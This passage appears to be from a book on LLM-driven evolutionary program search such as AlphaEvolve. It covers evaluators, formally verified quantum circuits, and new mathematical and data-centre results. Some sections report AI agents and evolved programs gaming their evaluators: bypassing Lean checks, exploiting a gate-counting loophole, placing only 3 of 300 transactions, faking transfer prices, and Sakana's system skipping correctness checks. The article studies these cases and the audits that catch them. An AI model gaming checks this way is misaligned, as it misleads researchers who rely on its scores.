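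Researchers can detect overfitting with held-out data, which are inputs kept out of the search and used only to test the finished program. The held-out score is reliable only if researchers don't use it to choose a program. If they test fifty finished programs on the held-out data and publish the best, they have made that data part of the evaluator.

The weakest evaluator is a language model's judgement. AlphaEvolve can use a separate model to grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity, and either add the grade to the scores or discard programs that fail. Relying on a model to judge whether an answer is correct is much riskier. In Google DeepMind's mathematics system Aletheia, one component proposes a solution, a second checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the checker accepts the solution or the attempts run out. The Decoder's *Deepmind's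 research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports a test on 700 open problems in which only 6.5 per cent of the answers were useful. The checker had presumably accepted many of the others.

### Cheap tests first

Strong evaluators are often slow, so AlphaEvolve has an option to run the easy tests first, called staged evaluation, which can save a lot of time. Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs and a full test of each takes an hour. If a one-minute first test rejects 95 per cent of them, the first tests take about 17 hours and full tests of the remaining 50 programs take another 50 hours, for a total of about 67 hours instead of 1,000.

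Cheng and colleagues suggest extending this idea across different kinds of evaluator. A new database method might be tested first with a rough cost formula, then with increasingly detailed simulators, then with an emulator, and finally on the real system.

When an early stage rejects a good program, the search loses that program and everything that might have descended from it. For example, a network-routing method whose advantage appears only in heavy traffic would fail a small first test. Passing a bad program is less serious because a later stage can still reject it. Early stages should therefore be lenient, though this reduces the computation they save.

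### Quantum programs that no computer can run yet

Sometimes the evaluator can't run the candidate at all. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and many of its most promising applications need thousands of them with error correction, far more than current machines offer. Ordinary computers can simulate only small or special quantum circuits. In November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI described a search that uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that a program works instead of running it (*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*).

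The researchers wrote a Lean library that defines quantum programs and rules for reasoning about them. A typical statement to prove is that if a program starts in a state that meets one condition, it ends in a state that meets another. The proof works backwards from the end. In an ordinary program, if x must equal 5 after the step "add 1 to x", then x must equal 4 before it. Quantum measurements have random outcomes, so in this library a state can meet a condition to any degree between 0 and 1.

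For each problem, people write a specification with blanks, which Lean marks with the word "sorry". One specification concerns fusion fuel, where an alpha particle moves through 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons. It sets the physics and the permitted error. The blanks are the circuit, its cost, and the proofs that the circuit is correct and costs no more than claimed. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then fill in the blanks. By default, their shared wiki archive accepts a new solution only if the proofs pass and the cost falls by at least 5 per cent.

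For four of the five problems, the measure of resource use is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, operations that are especially demanding on error-corrected machines.

| Problem | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
| Energy loss of an alpha particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
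| Dynamics of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-metabolising enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

The fifth problem is searching an unsorted list with several queries at once. The new programs need up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than the best published methods.

Most of the fusion gain comes from moving the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space to calculate their interactions, where the new circuit can exploit the rule that at most two electrons can occupy a point. The circuit needs 12.8 times fewer repetitions of its main step, although each repetition uses 1.42 times as many T gates. The number of qubits falls from 5,650 to 4,338. Together these changes give a gain of 12.8 ÷ 1.42 × 5,650 ÷ 4,338, or about 11.7.

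Most of the largest improvement in the table, for arcsine, came without formal proof. The agents first worked with a restricted set of gates, for which an ordinary computer can check a circuit in seconds. This stage brought the cost down to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times below the baseline. Lifting the restriction and requiring Lean proofs lowered it by a further 11 per cent. Formal proof was essential for the three physical simulations, which have no such quick check.

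The agents could edit files in their workspace, so they might have weakened a theorem, changed a definition or added a convenient assumption. A separate verifier therefore replays every submission in a clean environment. It checks that the theorems and all the definitions behind them match the original specification, that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the proved circuit cost equals the claimed one. Some candidates had bypassed the local Lean checks, and the verifier rejected broken proofs. It could not catch loopholes in the specifications themselves. For example, some candidates exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, a kind of three-qubit operation, to lower the count without improving the circuit, so the researchers and their agents had to revise the specification.

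The proofs establish the new resource requirements under the stated rules, but the size of the reductions is less certain because the researchers calculated the baselines from published estimates. For the enzyme, they chose a demanding baseline that included later improvements, which roughly halved the best published figure. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that the figures come from the company and that its announcement mentions no independent evaluation. However, anyone can rerun the proofs, since the team has published its library, specifications and solutions. The circuits for the physical simulations still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will probably have.

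### Re-running the winning programs

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, looked for exploits in the logs of 600 evolutionary runs. The runs covered five tasks and three search systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). Each combination of task and system had 40 runs of 200 iterations, and all runs used gpt-5-mini. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent samples for each task.

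The most striking case was transaction scheduling, the type of problem on which Cheng and colleagues had found the 34 per cent gain. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but it placed only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator rewarded throughput and did not check that the schedule was complete. When only programs that place every transaction are counted and both methods get the same number of tokens, AdaEvolve scores 1.02 times as high as independent sampling. OpenEvolve's ratio falls from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stays at 1.04 because all of its winning programs had placed every transaction.

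Once such a program appears, selection spreads it, because high-scoring programs are more likely to become parents and a child that keeps the trick scores just as well. The exploit scored about 21,000, while the best valid programs scored about 4,400. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. An archive that kept only the 40 highest-scoring programs would have contained nothing else, and the model would have been given only broken schedules as examples of success. Independent sampling can also produce an exploit, but it doesn't generate new programs from it.

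Taking the best of many runs makes the problem worse. The exploit was the best program in 3 of the 120 runs on this task, or 2.5 per cent. If every run independently had that chance, the exploit would appear at least once in 40 runs about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers would then report it as their best program, even though it would hardly change the median result.

Oved and colleagues found exploits in three of the five tasks. The goal in Cloudcast is to find a cheap plan for sending data between cloud regions, and the goal in PRISM is to find an efficient way to serve language models. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

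| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on the comparison with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | advantage falls from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | no data sent | 2 of 113 | less than 0.1 per cent |
| Cloudcast | false transfer prices | 2 of 113 | advantage falls from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | 2 per cent of requests served | 22 of 120 | none, because a filter excluded them |
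| Circle packing | no invalid answers | 0 of 120 | none |
| Heilbronn problem | no invalid answers | 0 of 120 | none |

The two mathematical tasks had no exploits because their evaluators check the finished object. The false prices in Cloudcast were the hardest to detect. The simulator took its prices from data the candidate submitted, so running the program again reproduced the same false cost. Oved and colleagues caught the false prices only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

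The frequency of exploits also varies with the model. Oved and colleagues checked 118 winning schedules from runs with gemini-2.5-flash, and all of them placed every transaction, but three winning Cloudcast solutions again had incorrect reported prices.

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves low-level programs for graphics processors, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Outside users tested the programs and found that some of the speed-ups were false. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let programs avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the evaluation code and said it would revise its results.

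### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to record whether each candidate did the whole job. PRISM's logs already contained the share of requests served, so Oved and colleagues could exclude its 22 bad winners without rerunning anything. They suggest storing one such number for every candidate, though this requires someone to think of the right number before the search starts.

Where the logs lacked this information, Oved and colleagues had to re-run programs. They went through each run in order and tested a candidate only if its score would beat the best valid one so far, so they re-ran about six programs per run instead of 200. Seven Cloudcast winners would not run again. An audit after the search also cannot recover the computing spent on an exploit. In three of the scheduling runs, every program near the top was an exploit, and they had to drop those runs.

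Cheng and colleagues recommend combining several measures, such as correctness, speed and robustness, and adding tests designed to expose cheating. They had seen candidate programs skip one stage of an evaluation pipeline and still score highly. Each added test slows every evaluation unless it runs only on the few programs that reach a late stage. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve's rewrite of an arithmetic circuit had to pass a strict late check that it still worked correctly before engineers included it in a new processor.

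When a result is formally proved, a person has to check the specification rather than the proof. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a reviewer must read for nine known quantum algorithms that AI agents had formalised in their framework. The framework ties each claim about resource use to the same execution as the proof of correctness. For Grover's search algorithm, a reviewer who trusts the framework must read 0.21 per cent of 37,742 lines, or about 80. A reviewer who doesn't must read 8.38 per cent, or about 3,200 lines, although most of that reading needn't be repeated for the next algorithm. These line counts don't measure how long the review takes, and a short definition can take a long time to understand.

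A strict specification can also rule out good solutions. Shirobokov and colleagues required their circuit for the light-sensitive molecule to work on all input states, including ones that cannot occur in nature, to make the comparison with the baseline fair. A circuit that is correct only for physically possible states might need fewer resources, but the verifier would reject it.

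## New results in mathematics

Evolutionary search has produced many of its results in mathematics, where an evaluator can often check a finished object exactly. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, starting each time from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of the problems, beat it on about 20 per cent, and fell short on the remaining 5 per cent or so.

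These figures do not measure how often AlphaEvolve would succeed on an open problem picked at random. The team chose problems on which a better construction counts as progress, whereas many open problems call for a proof. The 75 per cent is also hard to interpret, because Novikov and colleagues think that many of the matched constructions are already optimal and so could not be improved. The 20 per cent includes improvements of any size. In the nine examples that Novikov and colleagues illustrate, the gains range from less than 0.001 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

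### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result lowers a count from 49 to 48. Strassen's method for 2×2 matrices, on which the 49 depends, forms seven products. Two of them are

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Strassen's method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices computes the products a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. When they are added, a₁₁b₂₂ cancels and leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. Both products are also used in other entries, and this sharing lets the method use seven products instead of eight.

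In the tensor notation introduced with AlphaTensor, each product corresponds to one simple term u⊗v⊗w. The vector u gives the combination of entries from the first matrix, v gives the combination from the second, and w gives where the product goes in the answer. A decomposition is a list of terms that adds up to the tensor, and the tensor's rank is the smallest number of terms in any decomposition. A method with 48 products therefore proves that the rank is at most 48.

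Strassen's method multiplies 4×4 matrices by cutting each into four 2×2 blocks and treating the blocks as numbers. This works because its formulas never swap the order of two factors, which would usually change the product of two blocks. The method needs seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49. Applied repeatedly, it multiplies n×n matrices with about n^2.807 multiplications. A 48-product method applied the same way needs about n^2.792. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, which take six rounds of 4×4 splitting, the 48-product method needs (48/49)⁶, or about 88 per cent, of the multiplications Strassen's method needs.

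Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed long before AlphaEvolve, but Novikov and colleagues point out that they do not correspond to decompositions of the tensor and cannot be applied recursively. A simple example uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The product a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, so it needs to be calculated only once per row. Likewise, b₁b₂ needs to be calculated only once per column of the second matrix. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. The identity holds only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers but not of blocks, so the method works on 4×4 matrices of numbers but not on larger matrices cut into blocks. AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications works on blocks, but only in arithmetic modulo 2.

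According to Novikov and colleagues, finding a decomposition with fewer than 49 terms in ordinary arithmetic had been an open problem for 56 years. They may not have been the first to find one. In a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) credit an earlier announcement of a similar result.

AlphaEvolve improved the records for 14 matrix sizes. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix, it reduced the number of scalar multiplications from 93 to 90. At least one of the 14 improvements follows from another. Multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix amounts to computing two 4×4 products, so the improved 4×4 method automatically lowers that record from 98 to 96. For 3×3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the known 23, and nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

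The 48-product method used complex numbers, which is a drawback when the matrices contain only real numbers. One complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so 48 complex multiplications take more work than the 49 real ones in Strassen's method.

Dumas and colleagues showed that AlphaEvolve's method does not need complex numbers. A change of coordinates can rewrite any multiplication method by replacing the matrices A, B and C in the tensor with U⁻¹AV, V⁻¹BW and W⁻¹CU. U, V and W cancel out when these three matrices are multiplied together and the diagonal entries of the result are added up, so the rewritten method is still correct, and it has the same number of products. To illustrate, they applied such a change to Strassen's method, which does not need complex numbers, and got a version full of them. They then found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method into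 one with only rational coefficients. The resulting method works in any number system where one can divide by 2.

A year later, in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), the same three mathematicians searched versions of the algorithm related by changes of coordinates for one that accumulates less rounding error. By one standard measure, the error bound grows with matrix size as n^2.628 for their first version and n^2.335 for the new one, which needs somewhat more additions. By another measure, which uses only the largest entry of each input matrix, Strassen's method still has a slightly better bound. The number of multiplications has stayed at 48, and Dumas and colleagues were still working from that count in July 2026.

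### Sixty-seven problems

The largest study of evolutionary search in mathematics is *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), by two Google DeepMind researchers and two university mathematicians, one of them Terence Tao. They applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and set out to report every problem they tried, including those on which AlphaEvolve did badly. Some of the problems already had solutions. One was a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for which AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement (*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, 2026).

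For most problems they evolved search algorithms. They also tried what they call generalizer mode, where a program has to produce a construction for every size n and the evaluator averages its scores over many values of n. This is harder, but it can lead to a formula, which can then lead to a theorem.

Kakeya sets are the clearest example. Take a three-dimensional space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p, so that it has p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of size

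p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then proved the formula, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that Lean could check. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder that grows in proportion to p, so the new result improves only the smallest term.

In four dimensions, Deep Think's argument involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They also noticed that AlphaEvolve's construction was the same as a published one everywhere outside a three-dimensional subspace. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, although its language model could have seen it in training.

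A related problem concerns Nikodym sets, which contain, for every point in the space, a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. AlphaEvolve proposed a promising construction, but it used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and proved that the resulting construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known. Tao wrote a separate paper about the new construction.

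In two other experiments, on a two-dimensional version of the Nikodym problem, a hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's result. This version has q² points, where q is the square of a prime, and mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of them. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. When the researchers ran it again and told it that q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, it immediately found constructions of that order and eventually matched the known result.

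The second experiment concerned difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. A constant measures how small such sets can be, and the best upper bound on it was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't improve this bound alone, but lowered it to 2.6390 after the researchers supplied code for the classical family of Singer difference sets.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude from such cases that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always helped significantly. They attribute the best results to the combination of human expertise and AlphaEvolve's computation.

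Competitors' results can also guide a search. One problem asks how closely the convolution of a non-negative function with itself can resemble a flat block, on a scale where 1 would be perfect. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimisation, which follows the slope of the score. After seeing this, the AlphaEvolve team ran their search for longer. The search also arrived at gradient methods and eventually reached 0.961, using a function with 50,000 steps. The first improvement had evidently been easy and left a lot of room for more.

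On the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it kept finding irregular ones that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. Another problem was to slide n thin triangles, each pointing in a slightly different direction, so that together they covered as little area as possible. AlphaEvolve beat a known construction for particular values of n, but when it had to write one rule for all n, it fell short until the researchers suggested that construction as a starting point.

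### A kissing number and a problem of Erdős

The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593. Its evaluator took a fixed number of spheres and added up their overlaps. Rounding errors make a total of exactly zero unlikely, so the team accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and then used a mathematical argument to show that an arrangement with no overlaps exists nearby. The upper bound is 868, so the extra sphere closed less than half a per cent of the gap between the bounds.

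Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that, when every number in the second set is subtracted from every number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For large n, this minimum count is close to a constant times n. The constant is at least 0.379005, and any explicit step function of a certain kind gives an upper bound. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, about 0.15 per cent of the distance to the lower bound. The note-keeping system TTME later lowered it to 0.380862, bringing the total reduction to only about 3 per cent of that distance.

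### Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every network of n points contains either r points that are all connected to each other or s points with no connections among them. R(3, 3) is 6, so any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. One network of 60 points that contains neither 3 points all connected to each other nor 13 points with no connections among them proves that R(3, 13) is at least 61.

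In March 2026, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026), reported nine new lower bounds found with AlphaEvolve.

| Ramsey number | Old bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |
| R(4, 16) | 170 | 174 |
| R(4, 18) | 205 | 209 |
| R(4, 19) | 213 | 219 |
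| R(4, 20) | 234 | 237 |

Humans contributed mainly the scoring rule. A valid network earns one point per vertex, and this score is doubled if the network ties the record and quadrupled if it beats the record. Each program also returns a second, larger network that may contain forbidden patterns. If it contains fewer of them than a random network would, the program earns a bonus of up to half a point. Without the bonus, a program that had almost found a larger valid network would score no better than one that was far from finding one.

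The program for R(3, 13) begins with a circulant network, where the points sit on a circle and two are connected if the distance between them is on a fixed list. It then adds one point at a time. The new point must connect to at least one member of every set of 12 mutually unconnected points, because otherwise that set would grow to 13. Its neighbours must also be unconnected to each other, or a triangle would appear. The program tries several ways of choosing the connections, improves each briefly by simulated annealing, and continues with the most promising.

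Nagda and colleagues present AlphaEvolve as a single method that writes a search algorithm for each Ramsey number, whereas earlier researchers designed their own algorithms for a few numbers each. But the algorithms evolved for one Ramsey number do not seem to work for others, even when run for a long time. AlphaEvolve also matched every Ramsey number whose exact value is known, though for R(3, 3) and R(3, 4) the language model reproduced the answer from memory.

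Radziszowski's *Small Ramsey Numbers* (1994) is the standard list of these values, which he last revised on 24 April 2026. The revision credits Nagda and colleagues with the first five bounds in the table but still gives the old values for the other four, possibly because the latest version of their paper had appeared only three days earlier. It matters that they published the networks themselves, because listed bounds can be mistaken. The survey's 1995 edition gave a bound of 60 for R(3, 13) that later turned out to be wrong, and twenty years passed before someone established 60 properly.

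According to the survey, the old bounds for R(4, 18) and R(4, 19) came from general inequalities that relate Ramsey numbers to one another. This may explain why AlphaEvolve's gains there, of 4 and 6, were among its largest.

One of the nine records lasted only five months. Yu (2026), in *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252*, raised AlphaEvolve's lower bound from 237 to 252, a larger gain than AlphaEvolve made on any of the nine. Yu noticed that the record for R(4, 22) came from a circulant network of 313 points whose distances were the fourth powers modulo 313. He tried the analogous idea with fifth powers modulo 251, searched by simulated annealing among the distances this allowed, and found a network that works. In this case, choosing well where to search helped more than evolving the search algorithm. A desktop computer took about 1.4 seconds to check that the network has no 20 mutually unconnected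 points. Yu used a language model for literature search, checking and drafting, but credits it with none of the mathematics.

Nagda and colleagues considered it unclear whether simply prompting a language model could produce constructions of this kind. Cremer (2026) has since reported, in *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, that GPT-6 Pro did so when asked to improve the lower bound for R(8, 10). In three separate sessions, it produced a valid colouring that raised the record from 343 to 344. Cremer then guided a coding agent that raised this bound to 345 and the lower bound for R(6, 8) from 134 to 135. Two independently written programs and a standard software package confirmed the colourings.

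### Zarankiewicz numbers and hardness of approximation

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, adapted the Ramsey scoring rule to Zarankiewicz numbers and used OpenEvolve instead of AlphaEvolve. A Zarankiewicz number here is the largest number of ones that can be placed in a grid of m rows and n columns so that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine crossings. They determined three of these numbers for the first time: 116 for an 11×21 grid, 121 for 11×22 and 132 for 12×22.

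These values are exact because the new grids reach upper bounds that other mathematicians had already proved. Anyone can verify the 11×21 grid by checking its 219,450 combinations of three rows and three columns.

The paper also gives lower bounds for 41 other grid sizes, for which Bhan and colleagues know of no earlier explicit lower bounds to compare them with. In seven further cases where the maximum is known, the search found it in four and missed it in three, which suggests that some of the 41 bounds can still be raised. Each case cost about $15 to $30.

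Before their work on Ramsey numbers, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta applied AlphaEvolve to theoretical computer science in a 2025 paper with the same main title, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*. A hardness-of-approximation result limits how close a fast algorithm can get to the best answer, usually under an unproven assumption. Proofs of such results often need gadgets, small structures that translate pieces of a problem already known to be hard into pieces of the problem under study. A better gadget gives a stronger limit. AlphaEvolve found gadgets that led to new results on the travelling salesman problem and on dividing a network into several groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups.

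The paper also considers fast algorithms for random networks in which every point has the same number of connections. These algorithms must guarantee that no division of the network into two groups cuts more than a certain share of the connections. Under a conjecture, a single Ramanujan graph with a large cut limits how strong that guarantee can be. Ramanujan graphs are networks whose connections are spread about as evenly as possible. AlphaEvolve found one that gives a limit of 113/124 when every point has four connections. For the largest set of points with no connections between them, it found graphs that give limits of 17/36 with three connections per point and 74/163 with four.

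Finding the largest cut in a network is hard, but any cut the evaluator finds proves a limit, so a large one is enough. AlphaEvolve could therefore work with fairly large networks. Unlike the Ramsey bounds, these results are general statements about algorithms. They also took more human work. Nagda and colleagues say that designing proofs with a part AlphaEvolve could search for took significant effort.

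### Which records still stand

The table gives the latest date for which there is evidence that a record held.

| Problem | Old value | New value | Who set up the search | Who or what checked it | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for 4×4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 | Novikov and colleagues | exact evaluator; Dumas and colleagues derived a rational version | yes, as of July 2026 |
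| Kissing number in 11 dimensions, lower bound | 592 | 593 | AlphaEvolve team | AlphaEvolve team | yes, as of November 2025 |
| Minimum overlap, upper bound | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | AlphaEvolve team | AlphaEvolve team | no, 0.380862 in 2026 |
| Difference bases, upper bound | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Georgiev and colleagues | same team, with a public construction | yes, as of November 2025 |
| R(3, 13), lower bound | 60 | 61 | Nagda and colleagues | same team; listed by Radziszowski | yes, as of April 2026 |
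| R(4, 20), lower bound | 234 | 237 | Nagda and colleagues | same team, with a public network | no, 252 in August 2026 |
| Ones in an 11×21 grid | no exact value | 116 | Bhan and colleagues | same team, using a published upper bound | yes, the value is exact |

### How much mathematics this adds

Nearly all of these results are constructions, so each usually improves only a lower bound or only an upper bound. Lowering the upper bound of 68 on R(3, 13), for example, would take a proof that no suitable network of 67 points exists. Georgiev and colleagues likewise had no way to get strong upper bounds on kissing numbers from AlphaEvolve. General theorems are rare among the results, and the Nikodym theorem needed a human proof.

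Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to look for. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new idea. They also concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with more traditional methods.

They argue for its value largely on the basis of scale. Preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average, and the four researchers could work through dozens of problems without having to be specialists in those areas. On one inequality, a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars. The mathematician Damek Davis later tried to improve the team's best result for that inequality with a range of other optimisation methods and could not, so at least some of the easily obtained records are hard to beat.

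The constructions can also give mathematicians ideas. Besides the Nikodym paper, Tao wrote another inspired by AlphaEvolve's constructions for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture. A construction can have a structure that mathematicians recognise and generalise, even if it improves a bound only in the third decimal place and the new bound may be of little interest in itself.

Georgiev and colleagues also suggest running such a search on large classes of problems to sort them by difficulty. Problems on which the search fails could be labelled "AlphaEvolve-hard", which would show mathematicians where new ideas are most needed. However, the label would depend on who wrote the prompt. For example, it would have applied to difference bases until someone supplied the code for Singer sets.

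## New results in computing and engineering

A faster program can lose its advantage on another machine or workload, unlike a mathematical record such as the cap set of 512 vectors, which holds on any computer. The best evidence for an engineering result is therefore a measurement made after the program is in use. Google has reported such a measurement for a rule that AlphaEvolve found for its data centres.

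### Placing jobs in Google's data centres

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors. Engineers call that unused capacity stranded.

The problem resembles the bin packing that FunSearch worked on, except that every item has two sizes instead of one. When a job arrives, Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run it. A short function then gives each one a priority score, and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs some other objectives. AlphaEvolve evolved this function, starting from the one Google was already using.

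Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The function that Novikov and colleagues published is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and more when they differ, so the function favours machines whose free capacity the job would use evenly. The first two terms favour machines with more room.

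Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 64 GB free, so m is 0.125 and the score is −4.875. A ranks higher although B has more free memory. On B, the job would leave 2 processors with 56 GB, and much of that memory might go unused. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free would score −2.5, higher than both. Favoring emptier machines in this way is the opposite of the standard bin-packing rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin with room.

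The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that used historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. Novikov and colleagues then tested the new function on recent workloads not used in the search. It beat the existing function there too, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the function recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the computing resources in Google's fleet.

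The figure comes from Google, and the white paper doesn't explain how the company estimated the resources the old function would have stranded. But the new function did well on unseen data and then in real use, so overfitting to the simulator probably doesn't explain the gain.

The function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad formula would therefore waste capacity but could not cause an invalid placement, such as putting a job on a machine without enough memory, so the evaluator only had to measure efficiency.

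Google also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make the choice. Novikov and colleagues say the evolved code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can work out by hand, as above, why Borg avoided machine B, but could not get such an explanation from a neural network's weights.

### Applications that Google listed in 2026

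In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a list of AlphaEvolve's most significant applications in its first year. Four of these applications show how much the supporting evidence varies.

| Application | Baseline | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | apparently the earlier version of the same model | 30 per cent fewer variant-detection errors | Google's figure and a customer's statement |
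| Power grids | the team's own neural network | feasible solutions up from 14 to over 88 per cent | simulation |
| Quantum circuits | conventionally optimised circuits | a tenth of the error | Google's figure |
| Spanner database | apparently the existing rules | 20 per cent less write amplification | Google's figure for a product in use |

The list is a company announcement, not a peer-reviewed paper, and it describes the baselines only briefly. The DNA result concerns DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects sequencing errors. Variants are places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence, so 30 per cent fewer errors would reduce 1,000 wrong or missed variants to 700. Aaron Wenger, a senior director at the sequencing company PacBio, says the solution meaningfully raises the accuracy of its instruments. This is some confirmation from outside Google, but he gives no figure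 of his own. He also says the better data might reveal unknown disease-causing mutations, though this has not yet been shown.

The power-grid result concerns optimal power flow, which *Optimal Power Flow Using Graph Neural Networks* (2019) describes as finding how much power each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. Alternating current makes the equations nonlinear and the problem much harder. A neural network can propose an answer quickly, but the answer is usable only if it is feasible, meaning that it respects the grid's physical and operating limits. AlphaEvolve improved a network so that it gave feasible answers over 88 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent. The starting rate was low, and the new rate does not measure how close the solutions come to the lowest cost. Kohli and Vahdat, in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*,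 describe the grid work as a demonstration in simulations.

The quantum circuits helped run molecular simulations on Willow, Google's quantum processor. The circuits had a tenth of the error of "previous conventionally optimized baselines". The size of the gain is hard to judge without knowing how well the baselines were optimised.

AlphaEvolve refined the rules that decide when Spanner, Google's database, merges the batches in which it stores new data. Merging rewrites some of the data. Google reports that the new rules reduced write amplification, the ratio of data written to data originally submitted, by 20 per cent. If saving 1 GB had caused 10 GB of writing, it would cause 8 GB with the new rules. Google doesn't say whether it measured the reduction on live traffic or in a test, so this evidence is weaker than that for the job scheduler.

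AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Customers run the candidate programs it generates on machines of their choice and send back only the scores.

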